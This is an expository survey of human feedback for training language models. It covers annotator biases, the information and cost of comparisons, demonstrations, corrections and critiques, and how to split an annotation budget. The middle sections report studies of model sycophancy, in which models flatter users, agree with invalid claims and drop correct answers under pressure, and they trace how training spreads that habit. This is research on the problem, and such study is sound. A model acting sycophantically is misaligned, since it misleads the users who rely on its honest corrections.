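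The developer therefore needs other evidence. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased, which resembles calibration with a known goal. Developers could also show annotators pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models this way, using maths answers that stay correct when made wordier. An older reward model favoured the wordier versions, but newer ones can overcorrect and penalise them.

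*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the link between length and reward to the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, and argues that correcting one bias can push the model towards another. For example, Ferrara and colleagues found that a standard length correction, at its published strength, cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown from 58% to 70%. Their method, which estimates the bias during training, removed about half of the extra length without that side effect. It works only for biases that the developer names in advance.

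### Comparisons: flattery and confident tone

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A common explanation is that annotators reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three sets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from members of the public voting on an open website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, scored how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

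The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless, since a good answer should agree with a valid claim. But Chatbot Arena's figure of +23.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships is worrying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward.

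The difference may be due to who wrote the question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because an annotator who shares the user's mistake won't welcome a correction. Chatbot Arena's results fit this conjecture, since its voters are users of the site. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and models, so comparing them doesn't test the conjecture properly. A direct test would be easy to run by giving the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to people who didn't.

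The evidence on confident tone is less direct. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how far ahead a model's chosen answer was of its second choice on multiple-choice questions. Post-training made this lead two to twenty times larger, while accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four question sets. Annotators who reward confidence could have contributed, but the lead also grew during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the study did not measure whether people prefer confident answers.

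### Corrections: the pull of the draft

An annotator who edits a draft starts from its structure, facts and tone, and may never consider a very different answer. They may also stop as soon as the draft is good enough. Both habits would make corrected drafts fall short of what the annotator wants.

The evidence for this is indirect. The editors in Liu and colleagues' study stayed close to the drafts, but they had been told to, so we can't tell whether they were anchored by the drafts or just following instructions. A better test would be to give two groups of annotators different drafts for the same article, allow any amount of rewriting, and measure how much the finished summaries still differed.

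The harm from stopping early depends on how the developer interprets the edit. Suppose the system has written summary C of the beach post ("What to bring on a beach date?"). An annotator who wants coverage adds that it is a first date and that they are cycling, which produces summary B, and then moves on to the next task. With β = 1 and three equally likely goals, the developer could read this in two ways:

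| Belief (%) | Coverage | Brevity | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is what the annotator would choose from all six summaries | 44.9 | 35.5 | 19.6 |
| B is better than C | 42.2 | 15.5 | 42.2 |

Although the annotator made the summary longer, the first reading slightly raises the probability of brevity, because B is still fairly short. The second reading avoids that mistake by treating the edit only as an improvement. It doesn't separate coverage from voice, but it also doesn't treat the annotator's omission of some details as evidence that they don't matter. This is a reason to be careful about using lightly edited drafts as demonstrations, since SFT trains the model to imitate every word of the final text.

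### Critiques: missed problems and false alarms

Critics notice some faults more easily than others. Of the critiques collected by Scheurer and colleagues, 77% concerned coverage. Poor coverage may have been the summaries' main fault, or critics with the post alongside may have found a missing detail easier to spot than a slightly wrong tone. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of critiques alone.

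A developer may mistake an annotator's silence for approval. Suppose half of the summaries contain an invented fact and, independently, half have the wrong tone, and an annotator reports 90% of invented facts but only 20% of tone problems. If the annotator mentions neither, the chance of an invented fact falls from 50% to 9%, but the chance of a tone problem falls only to 44%. A model trained on these critiques will probably improve on facts while its tone stays much the same. Asking about each quality separately should help, because the annotator then has to look for both.

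Critics also report faults that aren't there, and this matters more as the system improves. Suppose an annotator flags 90% of faulty summaries and 10% of sound ones. If 71% of the summaries are faulty, the rate that Liu and colleagues found, only 4% of the flags are false alarms. If a better model makes errors in just 5% of its summaries, 68% of the flags are false alarms. The 90%, 10% and 5% figures are invented, but the share of false alarms will rise whenever faults become rarer and the annotator's accuracy stays the same. A developer who keeps acting on every critique could make good outputs worse.

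Whether an objection is a false alarm also depends on the standard used to judge the summary. Someone who checks only whether a summary is true, not whether the article supports it, would call the objection to *Planet Earth II* a false alarm.

### Whether later feedback can undo an earlier bias

A later kind of feedback can correct an earlier bias if the people giving it don't share the bias and the outputs they see differ in the relevant way. The passengers in the driving study could reject their own driving style because the researchers had included a car that drove defensively. If every option had been a slight variation on the passengers' own driving, they might never have seen the style they preferred.

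Shapira and colleagues make the second condition precise for language models. Only a pair with one flattering answer and one corrective answer can shift the reward of flattery relative to correction. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that flatter the user. With ideal training, the new share is

p′ = p · m₁ / [ p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀ ]

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over the flattering answers, m₀ is the same average over the corrective ones, and λ sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the comparisons favour honest correction strongly enough that m₀ is three times m₁. If the starting model flatters half the time, the share of flattering answers falls from 50% to 25%. If it flatters 99% of the time, the share falls only to 97%. A good starting model likewise limits the effect of biased annotators. If their comparisons give flattery the threefold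 advantage instead, a model that flatters 1% of the time ends up at 3%.

Fewer pairs also contrast flattering with non-flattering answers when the model almost always or almost never flatters. If it flatters half the time, half of all randomly drawn pairs contain one answer of each type. If it flatters 99% of the time, only 2% do, or about 200 pairs in 10,000. A strong bias in the demonstrations is therefore harder to remove later, unless the developer deliberately adds answers of the other type.

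Shapira and colleagues tested part of this theory with public reward models trained on comparisons. For each question where the user was mistaken, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers higher scores on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

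### Measurements across the training stages

Yang and colleagues measured the percentage of sycophantic responses from three open models after each stage of training, first SFT and then preference tuning.

| Behaviour | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
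| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference tuning increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after SFT, so comparisons weren't its main source in these models. But much of the SFT data came from other language models that had already been through preference tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sycophancy could have come from annotators' preferences by that route. Their results don't show that people who write demonstrations are sycophantic.

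Some of the tendency comes from even earlier. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested moved towards a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger. When the user merely objected to an answer, though, the base models mostly kept it, while every later version gave it up more often, starting with SFT where that stage was available to test.

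Preference tuning can add a good deal of sycophancy even if people don't prefer flattery. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that Olmo 3 wrongly gave in to users 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small one the rejected answer. The large model was over 22 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged, although the preferred answers in the pairs agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones.

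To check the cause, Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, and the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs had little effect, so the signal seems to have been spread thinly across the data. No human chose between these answers, but annotators who honestly picked the better one would presumably have picked the large model's most of the time, and so passed on the same habit without ever seeing an example of it.

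The results for Olmo 3 partly conflict, since Yang and colleagues found that DPO added only 3.3 points to its rate of dropping correct answers. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that all their models could answer, with a single challenge from the user, while Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cited sources. The SFT model already gave in 60.5% of the time under that pressure, which may have hidden a change that would appear in a gentler test.

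The evidence for Tülu 3 is more consistent. All three teams found that the SFT version gave in more than the version after DPO, so here preference tuning removed some of the earlier bias. But when Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and replaced the answers with ones from the same large and small models, DPO more than doubled the rate at which the model gave in. The starting model, prompts and method were the same, so the difference must have come from the answers in the pairs and how they were labelled.

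Correcting bias in the comparisons also leaves bias from the demonstrations in place. By default, the method of Ferrara and colleagues moves a model back towards the habits it had after SFT. If the demonstrations were too long, the corrected model's answers will be too. The developer can set a different target, but has to decide the right length because the votes don't determine it.

Corrections and critiques probably inherit bias in the same way, though these experiments didn't test them. An annotator who edits a flattering draft may fix its factual errors but leave the flattery, and a critic who has read hundreds of flattering drafts may stop noticing the flattery. Showing annotators an occasional draft from a different model would give them a point of comparison.

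## What a bit of human information costs

Random errors reduce the information in each piece of feedback, so two labels with the same price can carry very different amounts of it. Dividing price by information gives a cost per bit, which developers can use to compare sources of feedback. This cost is easy to calculate for comparisons and much harder for demonstrations, corrections and critiques.

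### From a label to a price

A choice between two outputs carries at most 1 bit, because it has only two possible answers. There are 24 ways to rank four outputs, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. That ranking settles six pairs but carries less than 6 bits, because some comparisons follow from others. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A is also above C. The difference between the number of pairs and the number of bits grows with longer lists. A ranking of nine outputs settles 36 pairs but carries at most about 18.5 bits.

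Only an annotator who never errs reaches these limits. Suppose the developer has no idea which of two outputs is better, and the annotator picks the better one with probability p. The choice then carries

information = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Developers rarely know p, but they can estimate it from how often two annotators agree. If the annotators are equally accurate and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

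agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% between annotators implies that each is right about 84% of the time, which gives 0.36 bits per label. At the commonly used price of $0.67 per human comparison, from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), each bit costs $1.84.

| Agreement | Accuracy of each annotator | Bits per label | Price per bit at $0.67 a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 | $4.48 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 | $1.84 |
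| 90% | 95% | 0.70 | $0.95 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | $0.67 |

If clearer instructions raised agreement from 73% to 90%, the developer could pay almost twice as much per label and still break even.

The same 73% agreement can come from a mixture of easy and impossible pairs. Suppose annotators always label 46% of the pairs correctly and guess on the rest. They agree on all the easy pairs and half of the others, for a total of 73%, but their accuracy is also 73% instead of 84%. A developer who can't tell the two types apart gets only 0.16 bits per label, at $4.23 a bit. Shared biases also inflate agreement, since annotators who all favour long answers will often agree without being right.

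A second opinion on the same pair adds less information than the first, as with the choice between A and C. At 84% accuracy, it adds about 0.2 bits and costs $3.27 per bit. A label on a new pair is usually a better purchase, unless the developer needs to be sure about a particular pair or wants to measure agreement.

The formula also assumes that the developer starts with no idea of the answer. If a language model has already labelled the pair and is right 95% of the time, a human label adds only 0.07 bits, at about $9 a bit. It is better to send people the pairs the model is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) tests this approach on two public sets of comparisons, with GPT-4o providing the first labels. With people labelling 6% of the data, each human label improved test accuracy 15.9 times as much as one on a randomly chosen pair in the first dataset, and 5.3 times as much in the second.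 The human labels presumably all took similar effort, so labels bought at the same price can differ greatly in value.

### The extra bits in a demonstration

A demonstration appears much cheaper per bit by comparison. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token of text gives a well-trained model about 3 bits of new information. At that rate, a 30-token summary would carry about 90 bits, and if it cost $1, each bit would cost about one cent.

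Most of those bits concern wording, though. An annotator who wants the summary to mention the bicycles can write "cycling", "biking" or "going by bike", and the developer learns nothing about the goal from the choice. The right quantity is the expected information gain about the goal, which excludes such choices.

In the beach-date example, the annotator's choice among the six summaries carries 2.39 bits in total, but only 0.47 bits are about the goal. Adding a thousand equally good rewordings of every summary would raise the total by about 10 bits without adding any information about the goal. Because there are only three possible goals, a demonstration of any length can reveal at most 1.58 bits about the goal.

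At $1, the demonstration costs $2.11 per bit of information about the goal, and at $0.50 it costs $1.05 per bit. The choice between A and C carries 0.44 bits, so at $0.67 it costs $1.51 per bit. Both demonstration prices fall within the usual estimates, so even in this tiny example we can't tell from those estimates which kind of feedback costs less per bit.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has to absorb irrelevant bits along with relevant ones, because nothing in a demonstration marks which features matter. In reinforcement learning, features that help tend to appear in the outputs with high rewards, and the rest average out. They tested this by letting training change only 13 numbers (208 bits) in a model. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on grade-school maths from 76% to 91%, while SFT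 reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT 84%.

These rewards came from checking answers automatically, so the experiment doesn't measure human feedback. The paper lists a score of 88% for the untrained model in another comparison, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to the test's format. Still, the difference between the two methods fits the argument that a demonstration contains much more than the goal.

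Some of the other bits are still useful because they can teach a base model how to write a summary. The price per bit of information about the goal leaves out this benefit, which may be the main reason to buy demonstrations early on.

Demonstrations also add less information about the goal as they repeat one another. In the beach-date example, the first demonstration provides 0.47 bits and a second from the same annotator provides 0.32, so at $1 per demonstration, the price per bit rises from $2.11 to about $3.17. Repeated comparisons lose value too, but the developer can choose a new pair that targets what is still uncertain. This helps explain why comparisons overtook demonstrations in Jeon and colleagues' grid worlds.

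### Corrections and critiques

A correction also contains information beyond the goal. An annotator could delete any of 325 continuous stretches from a 25-word summary, so a single deletion can carry up to 8.3 bits about which words were removed. Much of that information only describes where the system happened to make its mistake.

Suppose the system has written summary C of the beach post ("What to bring on a beach date?"), and the annotator can keep it or change it to B or E. Their choice carries 1.54 bits, of which 0.19 are about the goal. The comparison between A and C costs $1.51 per bit about the goal, and to match that, the correction could cost at most $0.28. If the annotator could change C to any of the six summaries, the correction would reveal as much as a demonstration, but it would probably take about as long.

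The price of an edit also depends on how often the annotator finds something to fix. Suppose checking a summary takes three minutes, fixing it takes another two, and the annotator earns $50 an hour. If 71% of the summaries contain errors, as Liu and colleagues found, each edit costs $5.19. If only 5% do, each edit costs $51.67, because the annotator reads about 20 summaries to find one that needs fixing. A summary that passes also provides some information, but less when the developer already expected most to pass. Learning whether a summary needs an edit provides up to 0.87 bits in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

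The information in a critique depends on what else the annotator might have said. If a remark is equally likely to concern any of four qualities, learning which one gives 2 bits. If 77% of remarks concern coverage, as in Scheurer and colleagues' data, and the rest are split evenly among the other three qualities, learning the topic gives only 1.14 bits on average, because the developer can usually guess it. A tenth remark about missing details adds little unless it names a new kind of detail.

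A single critique can also state a rule that would take many comparisons to work out, such as that a summary may contain only what its article supports. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe written feedback as richer than a one-bit reward but cheaper than a full demonstration. This ordering seems reasonable for specific remarks, but a vague one such as "could be better" may carry no more information than a thumbs-down.

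### Prices and times

The older price estimates for human data are less reliable than they look. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) gives $0.50 to $1 for a human demonstration, citing a 2021 paper by Kiela and colleagues on building test sets for language models. An appendix describes the same figure more loosely as the cost of annotating one example. *Balancing the Budget* also lists the comparisons in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* at $0.67 each, but that figure is an estimate, which *RLAIF vs. RLHF* calculates by multiplying Google Cloud's list price of about $0.11 per 50 words by an average of 304 words. The full range of list prices would give $0.55 to $0.78. None of these figures includes the cost of training annotators or hiring experts.

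Two other papers give prices for both human and AI labels. *HRLAIF* (2024) covers comparisons of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) covers labelling TikTok comments for hate speech.

| What the developer buys | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | $0.50–$1 | 2021 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Human comparison | $0.67 | 2023 | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
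| Human comparison, three annotators | ¥6.3 (just under $0.90) | 2024 | *HRLAIF* |
| Human label on a short comment | $0.083 | 2026 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| GPT-4o demonstration | $0.0023 | February 2025 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| GPT-4o preference label | $0.0011 | February 2025 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 label on a short comment | $0.001 | 2026 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |

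The TikTok annotators earned £9 an hour and spent about 25 seconds on each label. Specialist work pays much more. AITraining.jobs collects job adverts from many platforms, and its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports $400 an hour for attorneys.

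Rates for similar work also vary widely. In December 2026, the best-paying platform for law, medicine and finance advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying $24, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. All of these are advertised wages, so they exclude the platform's own charge to the developer.

The tasks have grown longer too. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train AI systems, follows a writer who joined a project at the data company Mercor. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions for a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. At three hours and $50 an hour, one task would cost $150, at least 150 times the older estimate for a demonstration. For that price, the developer also gets the list of criteria, which can help to judge other answers.

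At $400 an hour, a lawyer who needs three minutes to compare two answers costs $20 per comparison. With 84% accuracy, that makes $55 per bit. If the same lawyer spends three hours writing an answer, the demonstration costs $1,200, or 60 times as much as the comparison. The hourly rate drops out of that ratio when the same people do both jobs, leaving only the time each takes. Developers can therefore time a few annotators on their own task instead of borrowing a ratio from published prices. (The ratio also affects how best to split a budget.)

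AI labels cost far less than human ones, but they can still be expensive per bit of information. In *HRLAIF*, a simple AI labelling method cost ¥0.32 per prompt and chose correctly on 55.6% of the maths comparisons. A more careful method cost ¥0.35 and reached 80%. If either answer in each pair was equally likely to be the better one, a label from the first method carried 0.009 bits and one from the second 0.28, or roughly 31 times as much information for about 9% more money. Extra labels from the same model may also repeat its mistakes, whereas the calculation for human annotators assumed independent errors.

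Training compute adds little to the cost of human labels. Wang and colleagues estimate that it costs from $0.00002 per example for SFT on a one-billion-parameter model to $0.0003 for direct preference optimization (DPO) on an eight-billion-parameter model. That is three to five orders of magnitude less than human annotation, but $0.0003 is more than a quarter of the price of a GPT-4o preference label. Raghavendra and colleagues give a lower figure of about $0.00001 per example. However, they also report paying $1.75 an hour and training on 10,000 examples in about an hour, which works out to $0.000175 per example, within Wang and colleagues' range. Both teams trained fairly small models with a method that updates only a small add-on, so training a large model in full would cost more.

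### Bits per training episode

Some researchers also count bits in reinforcement learning, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while reinforcement learning provides a roughly fixed amount per episode, regardless of length. At one bit per episode, a run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits. At the same rate, the 5.3 million episodes used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided at most 5.3 million bits.

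According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, reasoning tasks of over 10,000 tokens yield less than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about 3 in pretraining. Tasks of a million tokens yield far less still. These figures are upper limits on what the model could learn, and the essay acknowledges that the value of a bit depends on its content.

The essay *bits per sample* also accounts for the model's success rate p. For a task with a one-token answer, seeing the correct answer provides −log₂ p bits, while learning only whether the model was right provides at most the binary entropy H(p). At a success rate of 50%, both figures are 1 bit. At 1%, they are 6.6 bits and 0.08 bits.

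This formula resembles the one for a human label, but bits per episode measure how much a training signal can teach the model for a given amount of computation. The price of human information depends instead on how much a person's answer reveals about what they want. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 10,000 comparisons at 0.36 bits each, or about 3,600 bits. The reward model can then score 5.3 million episodes, and the language model may learn a great deal from the scores, but the developer gains no further information about people's preferences. The two measures are closest when a person judges every episode, but they can still differ, because a verdict can teach the model how to succeed at a task whose goal the developer already knows.

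The number of bits also doesn't predict how fast a model improves. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, notes that reinforcement learning can improve a model noticeably in as few as ten training steps. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts provides a signal on every token but works less well. The essay argues that this is because the few bits in the reward all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in the text don't. Morris and colleagues make essentially the same argument about demonstrations.

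### Low-cost bits that no longer matter

A developer who always buys the cheapest bits could still waste money. At $0.67 each, Scheurer and colleagues' 5,000 comparisons would cost $3,350, and the 90,000 from the earlier Reddit study would cost $60,300. If the annotators were equally accurate, the larger set would contain up to 18 times as many bits at the same price per bit. But the reward model trained on the larger set was worse at predicting the choices of Scheurer and colleagues' annotators.

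The same problem arises within a project as the model improves. Comparing two badly formatted summaries may be quick and reliable, so each bit costs very little. But once the model formats every summary correctly, more of these comparisons won't change what it writes.

The best information to buy can have a very high price per bit. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that lawyers don't need a summary to include filing deadlines. Asking a lawyer takes six minutes and costs $40. The answer carries at most 0.08 bits, so the price is almost $500 per bit. But suppose that, if the developer is wrong, leaving out the deadlines would cause $100,000 of harm. If the developer could easily add them once warned, a reliable answer is worth $1,000 on average.

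## Dividing an annotation budget between demonstrations and comparisons

The value of a comparison depends on what earlier demonstrations have taught the model, so prices and bits alone can't determine how to divide a budget. Two teams have tested different splits by training many models. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a good split could match a poor one's performance with a quarter of the data. Wang and colleagues later found that, on most tasks, more than half the range of possible splits scored within 10% of the best. Both findings can be true because closing a small gap in score can take a lot of data.

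### Five splits of each budget

Raghavendra and colleagues did over 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. They mainly used two base models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. For each task they tried budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, and spent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each budget on demonstrations and the rest on comparisons. They trained each model on the demonstrations first, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then on the comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO). At first they assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. They never used the same prompt for both, because doing so had made the results worse in early experiments.

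Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone beat every mixture. With larger budgets, the best mixtures had a larger share of comparisons, often three for every demonstration. Results were similar with KTO, a preference-tuning method that learns from outputs individually marked as good or bad. In maths, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

Small budgets may favour demonstrations partly because of the training settings. With 500 examples split evenly, the model would take only about 30 training steps on the comparisons. Those steps were also small, because the team set the learning rate for DPO at a tenth of the rate for SFT.

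On summarization, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 with 75%. It helps to write out what each set contains:

| Budget and share | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, 25% demonstrations | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 20,000 examples, 75% demonstrations | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The larger set has more demonstrations and more comparisons, so a lack of comparisons can't explain its poor performance. The 13,750 extra demonstrations added very little. This suggests that the number of demonstrations matters at least as much as the ratio. After the first thousand or so, most of the money for further demonstrations would be better spent on comparisons.

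### The cold start in mathematics

Skipping demonstrations and starting DPO from the base model worked badly. The smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but improved only modestly at maths. Researchers call this problem a cold start, because preference tuning or reinforcement learning has little to build on if the model rarely produces the wanted kind of output.

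To find the cause, Raghavendra and colleagues read the model's answers to 50 maths problems. They checked whether each answer was correct, whether it contained any step-by-step reasoning, and whether it followed the exact format that the prompt asked for. One problem concerns a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The team compared four versions of the model:

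| Training | Answer to the boots problem |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | $200, with no reasoning |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered steps that repeat the same wrong line |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps and the right answer, $104 |

The 50 answers showed the same general pattern. The base model often replied with a word or a phrase, even though the prompt asked for steps. After training on comparisons alone, it attempted some reasoning but rambled and didn't learn the format. Its answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data. Spending 10% of the budget on demonstrations first largely fixed these problems, and Raghavendra and colleagues report that similarly small shares raised maths test results by 15% to 20%. In instruction following, where the base model's style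 was already closer to what they wanted, adding a few demonstrations improved results more gradually.

They attribute the cold start to DPO's penalty, of strength λ, for drifting from the starting model. Suppose a base model reasons in steps 1% of the time, and the comparisons imply a reward 0.3 points higher for such answers. With λ at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of a step-by-step answer by e³, or about 20, which raises its share to only 17%. Halving λ would raise the share to 80%. But if a few demonstrations had already brought the share to 50%, training with the original λ would raise it to 95%. In a blog post about this research, Raghavendra writes that if the model has already learned the style through SFT, preference tuning can improve accuracy without moving the model far.

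In the experiments, lowering λ helped maths only slightly, so the penalty probably isn't the whole explanation. The comparisons themselves may be another cause. To get answers worth comparing, the team first trained a Llama model on 1,000 demonstrations and sampled from that. Most pairs therefore probably contrasted two step-by-step answers. DPO learns only from the difference between the answers in a pair, so such pairs give the base model little reason to start writing steps. (Some pairs did differ in format, because GPT-4o, which scored the answers, marked down imperfect formatting.)

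This also means the split with no demonstrations relied on 1,000 demonstrations that its budget did not count. A developer who really had none would be asking annotators to choose between answers like "$200" and "$150", and might get even worse results.

A cold start can be more severe in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question. With four answers per question, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets all four wrong 96% of the time. At a success rate of 20%, this falls to 41%. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to turn questions into database queries, uses SFT first for this reason.

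People don't always have to write the demonstrations for this first stage. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) used 2,000 of a base model's own outputs, after filtering out the bad ones, to stop it from mixing languages and adding irrelevant text. That can work only if the model sometimes does what the developer wants.

Poor demonstrations can be worse than none. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), SFT on an existing set of worked reasoning lowered a video question-answering model's score on one test from 66.0 to 60.1. Even after reinforcement learning, the model did significantly worse than one trained with reinforcement learning but no SFT. The starting model was already strong, so it had less to gain from imitation and more to lose. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of methods for training AI research assistants, found that about half the papers it listed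 skipped the SFT stage.

### The near-optimal region

Wang and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't look for a single best ratio, because it changes with the task, the model and the training method. They look instead for all the ratios that do almost as well as the best one, and call this set the near-optimal region:

R = { r : P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) · max P }

Here r is the allocation ratio (the share of the budget that goes to demonstrations), P(r) is the model's score at that ratio, and ε is the loss the developer will tolerate. If the best split scores 80 and ε is 10%, the region contains every ratio that scores at least 72. Its width is the distance between the lowest and highest of these ratios. If 25%, 50% and 75% demonstrations score at least 72 but 0% and 100% don't, the width is 50% of the full range.

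The team tested the same five ratios and four tasks as Raghavendra and colleagues. They used three model families, with models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and one of 14 billion, and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the region covered 55% to 75% of the range on most tasks at a tolerance of 10%. The region was generally wider for larger models. Replacing DPO with GRPO gave similar but noisier results.

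They also measured how well a small model predicts the region for a large one:

transfer = (ratios near-optimal for both models) / (ratios near-optimal for the small model)

If ratios of 25%, 50% and 75% suit the small model but only 25% and 50% suit the large one, transfer is two thirds. The best ratio often changed with model size, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, but the regions of good ratios transferred much more reliably. This is partly due to how transfer is calculated, because almost any prediction will be correct for a large model that does well with almost any ratio.

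Wang and colleagues turn this into a three-step procedure. The developer trains the smallest model in the family with all five ratios at the full budget, chooses a tolerance between 5% and 10%, and uses the midpoint of the small model's region for the large model. In their data, the chosen ratio was within the tolerance in 94.3% of cases at 5% and 97.1% at 10%.

A simpler rule would be to spend half the budget on each kind every time. The following table shows how often each approach landed in the larger model's near-optimal region:

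| Models and task | Small model's ratios, 5% | Always half, 5% | Small model's ratios, 10% | Always half, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 95% | 20% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama, instruction following | 95% | 40% | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction following | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

An even split is fairly safe for a developer who can accept a 10% loss, but not for one who can accept only 5%, because the range of acceptable splits can be wide and still exclude an even one.

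A serious practical problem with the procedure is that the developer needs the labels before deciding which ones to buy. With a budget of 10,000 labels, testing both all demonstrations and all comparisons takes 10,000 of each, so the developer would have to buy 20,000 labels to find out how to divide 10,000. Leaving out both extremes still requires 7,500 of each. Wang and colleagues put the cost of the search at about $2, but that covers only the computing.

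Researchers who reuse public datasets don't face this problem. A developer who hasn't yet hired annotators might search for the best ratio using low-cost AI-made labels and then buy human labels in that ratio, but it isn't clear that the ratio would carry over. A small pilot with human labels would probably overstate the value of demonstrations, because small budgets favour them.

### How both findings can be right

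Raghavendra and colleagues compared how much data different splits need, while Wang and colleagues compared how well the resulting models score. Scores rise slowly once a model has a few thousand examples, so a split can waste a lot of data but lower scores only slightly.

Suppose a model trained with 25% demonstrations scores 60 with 5,000 examples and gains 2 points each time the data doubles. With 20,000 examples, it will score 64. If a model trained with 75% demonstrations scores 60 with 20,000 examples, it reaches 94% of the best score, so its split is near-optimal at a tolerance of 10%. Yet the developer could have got the same score from 5,000 examples with the 25% split, saving about $10,000 at $0.67 per example.

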